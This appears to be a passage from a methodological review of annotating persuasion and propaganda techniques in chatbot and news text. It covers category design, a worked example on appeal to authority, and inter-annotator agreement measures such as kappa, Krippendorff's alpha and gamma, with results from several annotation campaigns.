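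Chen and colleagues describe their method as free of any predefined list, and they supplied none, but GPT-5 mini was trained on a great deal of writing about persuasion, so its listing of rapport and moral appeals is unsurprising. The comparisons also limited what it could find, because a technique that both sides of a pair use equally explains no difference between them, so there was no reason to list it. Gemini 3, the fourth model in the experiment, appears in none of the five pairs, so a habit peculiar to it could have entered the list only by chance. The comparisons covered at most 500 conversations (five pairs, each with five batches of 20), or about a tenth of the corpus.

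Telling the model which side had won is a more debatable choice. It suits the purpose by directing attention to techniques that might matter, but it can also encourage the model to make its explanation fit the result. The results in the prompt were also preliminary and differ from the final figures.

### Merging, splitting and defining

A raw list of candidates is usually too long and full of near-duplicates. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which an adviser, usually a chatbot, argued for an assigned answer to a reasoning question. They began with 50 candidate strategies from open coding, which means reading without a preset list, as Salvi and colleagues did. Two trained raters applied all 50 to about 140 conversations. The researchers dropped three strategies that the raters never marked,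 kept those with adequate agreement between raters, and combined 25 strategies into 14 categories. Ten categories describe the adviser and four describe the participant.

Merging strategies into one category raises the category's rate, because in this catalogue a category is present if any of its parts is present. If five strategies each occurred independently in 10 per cent of conversations, the merged category would occur in 41 per cent. Jones and colleagues found "misleading statements", which has five parts, in 36.6 per cent of the conversations with a chatbot adviser, and "authority", which has one, in 6.5 per cent. Some of that difference comes from the grouping.

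Pruning techniques that annotators can't agree on may remove frequent ones. The labelling prompt still includes non-mathematical reasoning, examples and facts, but none of these is among the 14 categories. As a result, there is no reported rate for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, although the most similar technique, logical appeal, was the most common label in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of everyday chatbot conversations.

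Whether to split a category depends on what information a single label would lose. Muir and colleagues had 164 people in the United Kingdom rate 40 of their techniques on a scale from persuasion through manipulation to coercion, and also for harm and for how hidden the speaker's intentions would be. A statistical grouping of the ratings put 18 techniques in a persuasion cluster and 12 in a manipulative-coercive one, while ten fitted either. Of the two techniques under "appeals to authority", referring to one's own credentials fell in the persuasion cluster and referring to a superior fell in the manipulative-coercive one. A catalogue with one label for both would hide a difference that matters to the people these techniques are used on.

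Definitions need examples of what doesn't count, because annotators rarely struggle with the obvious cases. The rating rules of Chen and colleagues are a good model. They give each strategy a definition and examples for scores of 5, 3 and 1, and many strategies also have a note on a common mistake. For the strategy of asking about the user's situation, a chatbot scores 5 if it asks about the user's state, income and priorities, and 3 if it asks only for a general opinion. The common mistake is to count rhetorical questions. Salvi and colleagues instead write the exclusion into the definition. They label a mention of a book's popularity as social proof if the chatbot gives it as a reason to read the book, and as no technique if the chatbot reports it as a neutral fact.

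### Piloting, revising and freezing

A pilot shows whether the rules work for people who did not write them. Two members of Muir's team labelled 495 utterances from 12 conversations to find gaps and unclear categories. They then checked the list against theories of influence and tried it on 25 members of the public. Some of these people did not understand "concede argument" and "withdraw claim", so the researchers left both out of the main ratings but kept them in the taxonomy.

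The wording of the rules has to stay fixed after the last revision, because labels given under different rules can't be combined. A fair test of the rules also needs text that wasn't used to write them. Salvi and colleagues held out 75 product descriptions for this test. Jones and colleagues used the same set of conversations to decide which strategies were reliable enough to keep, to choose between labelling prompts, and to report how reliable the final categories were. Some strategies will have passed the reliability check by luck, so the reported reliability is probably somewhat too high.

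### Choices that shape every later number

The unit of text to label should match the comparison the study makes. Salvi and colleagues labelled each product description separately because a chatbot can praise one book and talk down another in the same turn. If they had labelled whole turns, many labels would have recorded both promotion and disparagement without showing which book received which. Chen and colleagues labelled whole conversations, which suits a study that measures each participant's opinion once before the conversation and once after. Annotators can read more text than they label. Under Chen and colleagues' rules, the labelling model reads the whole conversation but rates only the chatbot's messages.

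Most of these studies allow several labels per unit, and some cap the number. Poungpeth and colleagues allowed at most three per chatbot turn, so the rates of their 40 techniques cannot add up to more than 300 per cent. Logical appeal and framing alone account for 103 percentage points. Under this cap, a long reply with six techniques receives no more labels than a short one with three, and the less noticeable techniques go unlabelled. Salvi and colleagues used eleven separate yes-or-no decisions per description, so labelling one technique could not prevent another from being labelled. Jones and colleagues set no maximum but told the labelling model to ignore minor or incidental uses, which also lowers the rates, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the published numbers.

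A yes-or-no label does not distinguish a passing "studies show" from a page of statistics. On the scale that Chen and colleagues used, the vague phrase scores 3 for sources and numbers, while several named studies with figures score 5. Averages on such a scale are harder to interpret, because very different sets of scores can produce the same average. GPT-5 under the plain prompt averaged 1.81 for calls to action, the highest of the eight conditions. That could mean that about a fifth of its conversations scored 5 and the rest 1, or that about four-fifths scored 2 and the rest 1. The published standard error implies a spread closer to the first case.

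Whether a label requires intent matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because intent is hard to attribute to a language model and, as Muir and colleagues point out, users often don't know how its makers engineered it. But labels that ignore intent can apply very widely. In Poungpeth and colleagues' audit, 7,654 of 7,657 chatbot turns received at least one label. In their pilot, Muir and colleagues could label even a conversation from a setting without persuasion. They took this to mean that the taxonomy was broad enough, but it also suggests that labels such as "express opinion" and "be friendly and helpful" would fit almost any conversation. Salvi and colleagues' definition of social proof suggests a way to avoid this problem. It is based on a statement's function in the text, which an annotator can judge without guessing anyone's intent.

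Quoted speech needs its own rule. The labelling prompts of Chen and colleagues and of Jones and colleagues have none, which matters little when a chatbot is arguing for one side. But if a chatbot summarising the news reports that a senator called her opponents vermin, an annotator without a rule may attribute the senator's name calling to the chatbot. A sensible rule is to label only what the chatbot asserts or endorses, and to mark reported techniques separately. Negation is harder to label. "You don't have to decide today" uses the vocabulary of time pressure but relieves that pressure, while "I'm not saying your doctor is corrupt" raises the doubt it denies.

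The last choice is whether annotators may use knowledge from outside the text. Salvi and colleagues supplied the catalogue entry for every book, with its description, rating, number of reviews and genre. Annotators needed the entry to distinguish embellishment, a plausible claim that the entry neither supports nor contradicts, from fabrication, which the entry shows to be false. The prompt that Jones and colleagues used has categories for false statements but supplies no correct answers, so the labelling model must rely on what it learned in training. The prompt gives "pilots confirm" as an example of authority and an almost identical phrase as its example of a fabricated fact. Deciding whether the second label applies requires knowing what pilots really say.

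### Building techniques from smaller features

An older approach was to have annotators record small choices of words and grammar instead of judging techniques directly. Hamilton, Longo and Božić (2024), in *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic Features*, proposed that propaganda techniques break down into such choices, so a classifier could derive the technique from them and show which ones it had used. They took 22 features from Jeanne Fahnestock's manual of rhetorical style, each with 3 to 14 possible values. For example, the feature "tropes" includes hyperbole, and "aspect" records whether a verb describes a completed or a continuing action.

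Hamilton and colleagues had three annotators with a background in linguistics label 350 sentences from Da San Martino and colleagues' news corpus. In a trial on ten sentences, the annotators marked fragments of different lengths, so the researchers added a rule to choose the smallest fragment that captures the feature. They estimated that labelling a thousand sentences in a spreadsheet would take a year of full-time work, and built a web tool with suggestions from GPT-4 to speed up the work. They then trained GPT-3.5, now long out of date, to label the remaining sentences.

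Agreement between the annotators was low, and the study did not test whether the features help to detect techniques. Hyperbole should help to detect exaggeration, but it is harder to see how grammar would identify techniques that depend on the role a statement plays. For example, "According to the World Health Organization" has the same grammar whether a writer uses it to cite a source in a footnote or to shut down an argument.

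### A worked example: appeal to authority

Suppose a team wants to find where a chatbot relies on somebody's standing instead of giving reasons. Its unit is the sentence, and annotators may use only the text. The first draft of the definition is close to the category in Jones and colleagues, which covers appeals to experts, research or institutions:

*Draft: The text cites an expert, an institution or research in support of a claim.*

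The team tries this on four invented chatbot sentences and doesn't like the results. It then writes a second version:

*Revised: The writer offers someone's standing as a reason to accept a claim or follow advice. The standing may belong to a person, an institution, a body of research or the writer. Do not label a source that the writer names so that readers can check a claim. Do not label an appeal that the writer only reports or rejects. It makes no difference whether the authority is real or relevant.*

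| Chatbot sentence | Draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's 2020 guidelines recommend at least 150 minutes of moderate exercise a week for adults. | Yes | No |
| Every serious cardiologist agrees with this, so there is nothing left to discuss. | Yes | Yes |
| The advert says that doctors recommend the pill, but it names no doctor and cites no trial. | Unclear | No |
| I know more about medicine than anyone you will ever meet, so you can trust me on this. | No | Yes |

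The plain citation led to the largest change. It names a document that the reader can look up, and counting it as a persuasion technique would penalise a chatbot for giving its sources. The advert showed that the draft had no rule for reported appeals. The draft missed the boast in the last sentence because it cites nobody, though it is the purest appeal to standing of the four. The clause about real and relevant authorities follows from the decision that annotators use only the text, which means they can't check whether the cardiologists agree.

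The rules would include the revised version, with the cardiologists as the positive example and the exercise guidelines as the negative one. The note on common mistakes would list labelling every sentence that names an organisation.

Annotators could still disagree about the exercise sentence. If the user has just said that exercise is a waste of time, the mention of the World Health Organization may serve to add weight as well as to give a source. Annotators might then label the sentence if they saw the conversation, but would leave it unlabelled if they saw only the sentence. The team would have to decide how much context to show annotators. A pilot on real output would turn up more such cases than four invented sentences can.

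An annotator who answered "no" for the advert under the draft would find appeals to authority in two of the four sentences with either version. The rate would be 50 per cent both times, even though the draft counts a plain citation and misses the boast, while the revised version counts the boast but not the citation.

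## Measuring whether annotators agree

Two annotators who follow the same definition of appeal to authority can still disagree about a sentence that cites the World Health Organization, so the measured rate of a technique depends partly on who labels the texts. To measure this disagreement, researchers have two or more people label the same texts independently and then compare the labels. The simplest measure, the percentage of labels that match, is misleading here because most techniques are absent from most texts, and two people who almost always answer "no" will almost always agree.

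### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this problem in 1960. His measure, kappa, compares the observed agreement between two annotators with the agreement that their label frequencies alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of texts on which the two annotators give the same answer. The expected agreement, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree on average if each gave the same number of "yes" answers but assigned them to texts at random. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

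Suppose two annotators check 100 chatbot turns for technique A and then for technique B. The last column of the table adds the counts for both techniques.

| | Technique A | Technique B | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators say yes | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Neither says yes | 60 | 95 | 155 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
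| Expected agreement | 0.58 | 0.942 | 0.724 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Each annotator finds technique A in 30 of 100 turns. By chance, both would say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of turns and no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent, giving an expected agreement of 58 per cent. They actually agree on 80 per cent, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. Each annotator finds technique B in only three turns, so chance alone would produce 94.2 per cent agreement, and their actual agreement of 96 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.31. Nearly all of that agreement is on turns where neither annotator found technique B, and they both found it in just one turn.

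The kappa for technique B is also fragile, because it depends on only five turns. If the annotators had marked two turns in common instead of one, it would have been 0.66.

### One figure for a whole catalogue

Researchers who want a single agreement figure for a catalogue have to combine the results for its techniques. A macro average is the mean of the separate kappas, which is 0.42 in the example. A micro average is one kappa computed from all the decisions pooled together, which is 0.56, higher than the kappa of either technique.

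This odd result comes from the expected agreement. Pooling replaces the two rates of 30 and 3 per cent with a single rate of 16.5 per cent, which lowers the expected agreement to 72.4 per cent, compared with an average of 76.1 per cent when the techniques are treated separately. The annotators therefore get credit for knowing that technique A is common and technique B is rare, even if they never pick the same turns. If they had placed their labels at random within each technique, the pooled kappa would still have been about 0.13.

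A long catalogue makes the difference between pooled kappa and the macro average larger. With 38 more techniques that neither annotator ever used, the pooled kappa in the example would rise from 0.56 to 0.63. The macro average would stay at 0.42, because kappa is undefined for an unused technique (the formula divides zero by zero), so the average leaves it out.

In Poungpeth and colleagues' audit of everyday chatbot conversations, two expert annotators labelled 53 chatbot replies with the 40-technique catalogue. The macro-averaged kappa was 0.597, while the micro-averaged kappa, which pools all 53 × 40 = 2,120 yes-or-no decisions, was 0.847. Rare techniques can produce such a gap. If one annotator found threats in a single reply and the other found none, they would agree on 52 of the 53 replies, but the agreement expected by chance would also be 52, so the kappa for threats would be 0. The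 macro average would give that zero the same weight as the kappa for logical appeal, the most common technique in the audit. The micro average would count it as one disagreement among 2,120 decisions. The 0.847 therefore mostly reflects agreement on the common techniques, and the reported rates of rare techniques deserve much less confidence.

It is also unclear whether those values precede discussion. Poungpeth and colleagues write that the annotators worked independently, then met and resolved disagreements through discussion, "which resulted in" the two kappas. Taken literally, the values describe agreement after the meeting. But if the annotators had resolved every disagreement, both kappas would be 1. Some differences evidently remained, because the researchers later counted a technique as present if either annotator had marked it. The figures may come from a partly finished discussion,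 or from before it, with a loosely worded sentence. A kappa of 0.847 would be remarkable for two people working alone with 40 techniques and unremarkable for two people who had just talked through their answers. (For 65 Reddit comments, a similar process gave 0.906 and 0.912.)

A separate kappa for each technique is more informative than either average. *UkrMeme* (Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova, 2026) reports these for 200 Ukrainian wartime memes, which two native speakers labelled independently using the 22-technique meme list and a "no propaganda" label. It includes only labels that at least one annotator used five times or more. Kappa was 0.776 for "no propaganda", 0.511 for smears, 0.506 for appeal to fear or prejudice, 0.338 for name calling and 0.149 for loaded language. The mean was 0.404, or 0.37 without the "no propaganda" label, so the annotators agreed much more on whether a meme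 contained any technique than on which one it contained.

Andrushko and colleagues attribute the low kappa for loaded language, 0.149, to the label's rarity rather than to poor annotation. Rarity does make the value unstable, but the disagreement is real. If each annotator had applied the label to ten memes, a kappa of 0.149 would mean that they had only about two of those memes in common.

### Alpha and gamma

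Kappa works for two annotators who answer the same questions about the same texts. Large campaigns rarely look like that, since dozens of people each label a different selection. A common choice for them is the alpha of Klaus Krippendorff, who developed it for content analysis. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, expresses it in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

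For yes-or-no labels, Dₒ is the share of compared answers that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone drew pairs at random from all the answers, regardless of who gave them. For technique A, 20 per cent of the compared answers differ and 42.2 per cent of random pairs would, so alpha is 1 − 0.200 / 0.422 = 0.53, almost the same as kappa. For technique B, alpha is 0.32. Alpha has the advantage of handling missing answers and any number of annotators.

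Alpha can also count some disagreements as smaller than others. If one annotator labels a meme with smears and loaded language and another with smears alone, they partly agree. A weighting called MASI, which Rebecca Passonneau published in 2006, counts this as two-thirds of a full disagreement. With that weighting, alpha for the Ukrainian memes was 0.406. Andrushko and colleagues also calculated five other measures that compare whole sets of labels. After correction for chance, these ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 for the same annotations, so an agreement figure means very little unless the measure is named.

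Spans are harder, because there is no fixed list of questions. One annotator may mark "a disgraceful, shameful betrayal" as a single span of loaded language, another may mark only "shameful", and a third may mark nothing. In 2015 Yann Mathet, Antoine Widlöcher and Jean-Philippe Métivier published gamma, which first works out which span from one annotator corresponds to which span from another. For two annotators, it works as follows:

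1. List every span from both annotators, with its start, its end and its label.
2. Calculate the cost of matching each possible pair. For position, add the distance between the two starts to the distance between the two ends, divide by the combined length of the spans, and square the result. Then add a cost for the labels, usually 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.
3. Set a cost, usually 1, for leaving a span without a partner.
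4. Find the set of matches that uses every span once and has the lowest total cost. Divide that cost by the average number of spans per annotator to get the observed disorder.
5. Move the annotators' spans to random places in the text, find the cheapest set of matches again, and repeat this many times. The average is the expected disorder.
6. Calculate γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder.

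Suppose one annotator marks characters 100 to 124 and another marks characters 100 to 130, with the same label. The penalty for position is ((0 + 6) / (24 + 30))², or about 0.01, so the difference at the end hardly matters. The total penalty would be about 1.01 if the second annotator had chosen another label, and 1 if they had marked nothing.

A simpler alternative is overlap F1. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) used it for a corpus of Indian news in which annotators had marked 3,922 spans. A score of this kind matches each span from one annotator with the span from the other that overlaps it most, then records the fraction of the first span that the overlap covers. The average of these fractions serves as precision (P). Swapping the annotators gives recall (R), and F1 is 2PR / (P + R). In the example with characters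 100 to 124 and 100 to 130, precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89.

Overlap F1 does not correct for chance, so annotators who mark long passages score well partly because long passages tend to overlap. Afroz and colleagues report a score of 0.63 on 20 articles containing only 46 spans. They deliberately included ambiguous cases, which should lower the score, but they also repeated labelling and discussion until agreement was satisfactory, which should raise it.

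### Two campaigns on news articles

Da San Martino and colleagues chose gamma for their 2019 news corpus partly because it allows overlapping spans, such as an expression of doubt that contains name calling. In a pilot, four professional annotators labelled six articles. Gamma was 0.34 for the spans alone and 0.31 for spans and labels together. The annotators then worked in two pairs. The members of each pair labelled about 220 articles independently, then discussed every span with a consolidator. Gamma for the spans alone was 0.30 in one pair and 0.34 in the other, no better than in the pilot. With labels included, it was 0.24 and 0.28.

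Gamma fell only slightly when technique labels were also compared, which suggests that annotators who marked the same words usually named the same technique. Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that most disagreements arose because one annotator missed something.

Their other figures only partly support this. In the independent stage, 11,122 spans were marked by only one annotator, and 5,921 of these (53 per cent) survived into the final labels. In those cases the other annotator had missed something, but in the other 47 per cent the people at the meeting sided with the annotator who had marked nothing. The survival rate was 70 per cent for one annotator and 31 per cent for another, so some people marked much more freely than others. If each surviving span corresponds to one final label, about four-fifths of the corpus's 7,485 labels were originally marked by only one person.

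The 2023 campaign was much bigger. About 40 annotators, most of them media analysts or linguists, used the 23-technique list to label roughly 1,600 articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian. They had a 60-page guide published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, took an online course, labelled practice documents and met regularly. At least two annotators labelled each article. Stefanovitch and Piskorski nevertheless found an alpha of only 0.342, about half the recommended minimum of 0.667. Annotators whom the senior annotators rated highly averaged 0.415, and the others averaged 0.250.

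Those figures predate consolidation, so they describe the difficulty of the task better than the quality of the final corpus. To estimate that quality, Stefanovitch and Piskorski calculated alpha between two of the senior annotators, called curators, on articles both had labelled independently. It was 0.588, still below the minimum. Agreement between two people is also weak evidence of the quality of a corpus in six languages.

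Stefanovitch and Piskorski also measured disagreement for each technique. They took pairs of spans where two annotators had marked nearly the same text, with lengths within 10 per cent of each other, and counted how often the labels differed. They repeated the count within the half of the annotators who agreed most with their colleagues and within the other half. The table shows a selection of the results.

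| Technique | All annotators | Higher-agreement half | Lower-agreement half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Name calling or labelling | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.315 |
| False dilemma or no choice | 0.400 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| Casting doubt | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.456 |
| Repetition | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Red herring | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1.00 |

People seem able to learn to identify false dilemma, since the better annotators rarely disagreed about it. Even the better annotators disagreed about red herring. Repetition was defined inconsistently, and the better annotators disagreed about it more than the rest did. Doubt often forms part of another technique, so two people can reasonably label the same passage differently. Many of the values for rarer techniques are round fractions, such as 0.500 and 1.00, which suggests that they depend on a handful of spans.

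Loaded language has one of the lowest rates of disagreement in the 2023 campaign and the lowest kappa in the Ukrainian memes. The texts and annotators differ, but so does the treatment of missed labels. The 2023 figures cover only passages that both annotators had marked, while kappa also counts cases in which one annotator saw nothing. Both results would make sense if loaded language is easy to name once someone has noticed it and easy to overlook. (It was also the label that annotators most often confused with others in absolute numbers, because it is so frequent.)

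Common labels can also inflate an overall agreement figure. Stefanovitch and Piskorski built a measure of agreement between annotators who had never worked on the same document, or even in the same language. It uses a model that converts text into numbers representing its meaning to find similar spans across the corpus, then checks whether their labels match. Annotators labelled one Italian span containing the word for "fascists" as loaded language, for example, but a similar Polish span as name calling. Among the four most active curators, 56.7 per cent of similar spans had matching labels after the first round of consolidation. The figure fell to 32.3 per cent without loaded language and name calling, which make up nearly half of the corpus. The measure is rough, since close to half of the mismatches the researchers checked by hand involved unrelated passages.

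Regular meetings with the annotators revealed several causes of disagreement. Some annotators let their own opinions decide what counts as a value or an authority. Some did not realise that, under the rules, calling an idea unpopular is also an appeal to popularity. Others took the name of the "simplification" family literally and marked any passage that seemed too simple, instead of looking for particular patterns of reasoning. Media analysts tended to use background knowledge, which the guide forbade, and to confuse labelling with fact-checking. Stefanovitch and Piskorski traced disagreements to cultural differences in perception only for loaded language and name calling.

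They conclude that most disagreement came from annotators not following the guide. This is encouraging, because training can correct it, but they base the conclusion on what came up in meetings, not on a count of causes. The conclusion also fits poorly with techniques such as red herring, on which even the better annotators disagreed more often than not.

### Agreement with the final labels is a different quantity

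Some published figures are far higher than any of these. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports alphas of 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56 for three annotators of 950 English memes, and describes the average of 0.77 as high agreement between annotators. But each alpha compares one annotator with the consolidated labels, which that annotator helped write.

The example of technique A shows how much difference this makes. The two annotators agree on 20 turns and each mark 10 others, for a kappa of 0.52. Suppose they meet and decide to keep all 40 marked turns. Each annotator had marked 30 of those 40 and nothing else, so each now has a kappa of 0.78 with the consolidated labels. If they keep only the 20 turns they had in common, each has a kappa of 0.74. Both figures are well above 0.52, even though the original labels are the same. (If they adopted one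 annotator's 30 turns, that annotator would score 1 and the other would stay at 0.52.)

The procedure for the memes probably raised the agreement values further. The annotators settled the labels for each meme's text with three consolidators, and could see those labels when they annotated the complete meme. The team also discarded five memes on which it could not reach a conclusion.

In the 2019 news corpus, where both comparisons are available, gamma for spans was 0.30 and 0.34 between annotators. It was higher, between 0.42 and 0.76, when Da San Martino and colleagues compared individual annotators with the consolidated labels. The next table lists the two kinds of figure separately. Its last row comes from *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), which studied a later and much larger meme annotation campaign.

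| Source | Measure | Between independent annotators | Annotators against consolidated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Gamma, spans only | 0.30 and 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.76 |
| Da San Martino and colleagues | Gamma, spans and labels | 0.24 and 0.28 | 0.39 to 0.74 |
| Stefanovitch and Piskorski | Alpha | 0.342 | – |
| Andrushko and colleagues | Alpha with MASI | 0.406 | – |
| Dimitrov and colleagues, memes | Alpha | – | 0.56, 0.83 and 0.91 |
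| Bassi and colleagues | Kappa, by session | – | About 0.2 to 0.5 |

Agreement on the Ukrainian memes gives little support for the idea that memes are easier to label than news, despite the scores of 0.77 for memes and 0.342 for news. Independent annotators labelled the Ukrainian memes with the same 22 techniques that Dimitrov and colleagues used.

Agreement with the consolidated labels is still useful for checking individual annotators. If one annotator scores 0.56 and their colleagues score 0.83 and 0.91, that annotator either missed a good deal or was overruled in most disagreements, and a project manager would want to find out which.

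### Whether agreement shows correctness

Two annotators who both take "simplification" literally will agree with each other and both be wrong. Researchers therefore need a standard from outside the team to measure how closely agreement tracks correctness. In the study by Bassi and colleagues, two companies labelled about 10,000 memes with the 22-technique list. Two annotators labelled each meme separately and then settled the labels with a consolidator. Every week, an outside expert in argumentation and persuasion techniques relabelled about 100 of the finished memes, 1,661 in all, and met the teams to discuss their mistakes.

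For each weekly session of the larger team, Bassi and colleagues calculated the kappa between annotators and the annotators' kappa with the expert. The correlations between the two were low and not statistically significant, so in weeks when the annotators agreed more with one another, they were not reliably closer to the expert. Bassi and colleagues conclude that agreement alone does not indicate correctness.

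The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the larger team had only about 13 sessions. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The study does show that agreement cannot replace an outside check, because agreement scores don't detect mistakes that annotators share.

Discussion brought the annotators' labels considerably closer to the expert's. Individual annotators' average kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 across sessions, while that of the consolidated labels ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. Part of the gain may be artificial if the expert could see the consolidated labels while checking them. The consolidated labels still differed from the expert's in many places, and a researcher who treats them as the truth will carry those differences into the training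 or testing of any automatic labeller.

Bassi and colleagues sorted the mistakes in the consolidated labels into three types:

- Missed (1,102 cases): the expert found a technique that the team had not marked.
- Incorrect (706 cases): the team marked a technique that the expert judged to be absent.
- Substituted (193 cases): both marked the same stretch of text but named different techniques.

Missed techniques make up 55 per cent of the total. This fits earlier reports, in which Da San Martino and colleagues attributed most disagreement in the news corpus to missed spans, and Dimitrov and colleagues said the same of their memes. However, the count of substitutions is too low because Bassi and colleagues could identify them only in the text of a meme, where spans can overlap. If a team labelled a complete meme as smears and the expert labelled it as transfer, the mistake was counted as one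 missed technique and one incorrect technique.

Incorrect labels came in bursts in the third and seventh weeks, when the larger team often misapplied the labels for thought-terminating cliché, loaded language and repetition. These errors faded soon after the expert explained them. Missed labels persisted throughout the campaign, especially for loaded language, name calling and smears, and feedback did less to reduce them. Bassi and colleagues suggest that incorrect labels come from misunderstood definitions, while missed labels also come from overload and lapses of attention, since annotators have to keep 22 techniques in mind. If so, a longer guide would do little to reduce missed labels, which were the most common mistake. Asking about one technique at a time might help more, though it would take longer.

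Errors fell after the first week, but no team worked without an expert for comparison, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Expert time is also expensive. Bassi and colleagues built a model that schedules the expert's visits according to the team's current error rate. In the model, this schedule made the campaign about 14 per cent cheaper than weekly visits would, though they warn against taking the figure literally.

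In this study, a label is "incorrect" if the expert rejected it. The expert is also a single person, and the research team checked a sample of the expert's labels only informally. Bassi and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree and make mistakes.

### Disagreement worth keeping

All of this assumes that each text has one right set of labels. Bassi and colleagues describe an alternative called perspectivism. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that some labelling tasks, such as identifying types of verb, can have an objective answer, while others allow several valid readings. Valerio Basile and others argue that for irony and hate speech, models benefit from training data that preserves the differences between annotators. Strong perspectivism keeps every annotator's labels through training and testing. In a weak form, which Bassi and colleagues adopted, annotators merge their readings in discussion.

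The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when a technique's definition refers to an audience. Stefanovitch and Piskorski found cultural differences with loaded language. The same word can be an insult in one country and a plain description in another, so if a Polish and an Italian annotator disagree about it, a curator who overrules one of them discards information about how readers respond.

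The case is weaker for techniques that depend on the structure of an argument. A passage either replaces an opponent's position with another or it does not, and an annotator who marks a straw man without checking what the opponent said has made a mistake. Bassi and colleagues take this view of the whole task, accepting some room for interpretation but insisting that annotators follow the basic rules. A low kappa can result from differences in interpretation or from mistakes, and the score alone cannot show which.

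Political disagreement between annotators is the hardest kind to handle. In early trials with ordinary online workers, Da San Martino and colleagues found that people were unlikely to recognise propaganda in a text that agreed with their own beliefs, so they hired professionals. A perspectivist could argue that these misses are worth recording because they show which readers fail to notice a technique. But the labels would then describe the readers as well as the text, and a model's technique profile would change with the politics of the people who labelled its output.

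Keeping each annotator's labels lets researchers decide later how to treat disagreements. For example, they could report that both annotators found technique A in 20 per cent of turns and that at least one found it in 40 per cent. Consolidated labels give only one rate, which could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent. Bassi and colleagues have released their individual labels alongside the final ones on a page called *Annotation of Persuasion Techniques on Memes*.

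## Overlapping categories and translation between catalogues

Some disagreement between annotators comes from the catalogue itself. When two labels fit the same passage, careful annotators can choose different ones, and training won't prevent this unless the rules specify which label to use. The remedy depends on how the two categories overlap.

### Four ways for categories to overlap

Some labels are near-synonyms. In the 25-technique list for Slavic languages, casting doubt concerns a target's abilities and credibility, while questioning the reputation concerns its morals and general standing, but both definitions mention the target's "character". Piskorski and colleagues write that one way to cast doubt is to point to things the target tried and failed to do. Yet in their Polish example of questioning the reputation, a speaker tells opponents that they governed for 20 years and failed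 to prepare the country for war. An annotator who had studied the definitions could reasonably label that sentence as casting doubt.

Whataboutism and appeal to hypocrisy overlap, since both accuse an opponent of double standards. By rule, whataboutism changes the subject, while an appeal to hypocrisy stays on the same topic or a closely related one. Annotators therefore have to decide how closely two topics are related.

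One technique can also contain another. A straw man is a type of red herring, because it changes the subject by replacing an opponent's argument with a different one. A conversation killer is a form of loaded language. Piskorski and colleagues mention both relationships in their definitions but list all four techniques separately. If annotators always choose the narrower label, the count of red herrings will leave out every straw man.

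Other techniques reinforce each other. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Why would anyone take budget advice from that failed casino owner?" The whole question casts doubt, mostly through the name calling in its last three words. Similarly, Piskorski and colleagues note that an appeal to fear often comes with a false dilemma when the speaker names only two options. Their example of a false dilemma, the claim that people must take Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine or die, is also an appeal to fear. Both labels are correct, and an annotator who leaves one out loses information.

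Finally, two categories can describe a text at different levels. Loaded language concerns wording, while causal oversimplification is a pattern of argument in which X is taken to be the only cause of Y because Y came after X. A sentence can have either or both. Under the guidelines for the 2023 news campaign, annotators should mark only the emotive phrase for loaded language, but should mark an appeal to values or authority together with the claim it supports. A short span of loaded language therefore often lies inside a longer span.

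This may explain why annotators disagreed about the word "fascist" in the 2023 news corpus. They labelled it as loaded language, name calling and, in Russian, repetition. All three labels could be right, because the word is emotive, it classifies people, and the Russian writer may have used it several times.

### Telling confusion from co-occurrence

Confusion occurs when two annotators give different labels to the same text, while co-occurrence means that a text contains two techniques. They are easy to mix up because in both cases the same words have two labels.

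Suppose two annotators have each labelled the same 100 spans as loaded language, name calling or both.

| Labels given | Spans |
|---|---|
| Both annotators say loaded language only | 50 |
| Both annotators say name calling only | 20 |
| Both annotators give both labels | 12 |
| One says loaded language only, the other name calling only | 18 |

The annotators agree completely on 82 spans. They both mark loaded language and name calling on 12 of those, which is co-occurrence. On the 18 spans where they disagree, one marks only loaded language and the other only name calling, which is confusion. If each annotator chose loaded language on half of the 18, kappa would be 0.56 for loaded language and 0.63 for name calling.

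The way researchers process the labels can turn confusion between two categories into co-occurrence, or the reverse. If they keep every label that either annotator gave, the 18 disputed spans will carry both labels, and co-occurrence will rise from 12 spans to 30. If they allow only one label per span, co-occurrence will fall to zero, and the annotators will have to choose between two correct labels for the 12 spans. Annotators who chose at random would differ on about six of these, which would raise confusion from 18 spans to about 24, even though they understood the text as before.

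Researchers can let annotators give a span several labels and keep a record of each annotator's choices. When two annotators label a span differently, researchers can then ask each whether the other's label also fits. If both say yes, the techniques co-occur and each annotator had stopped after one label. If both say no, they understand the definitions differently.

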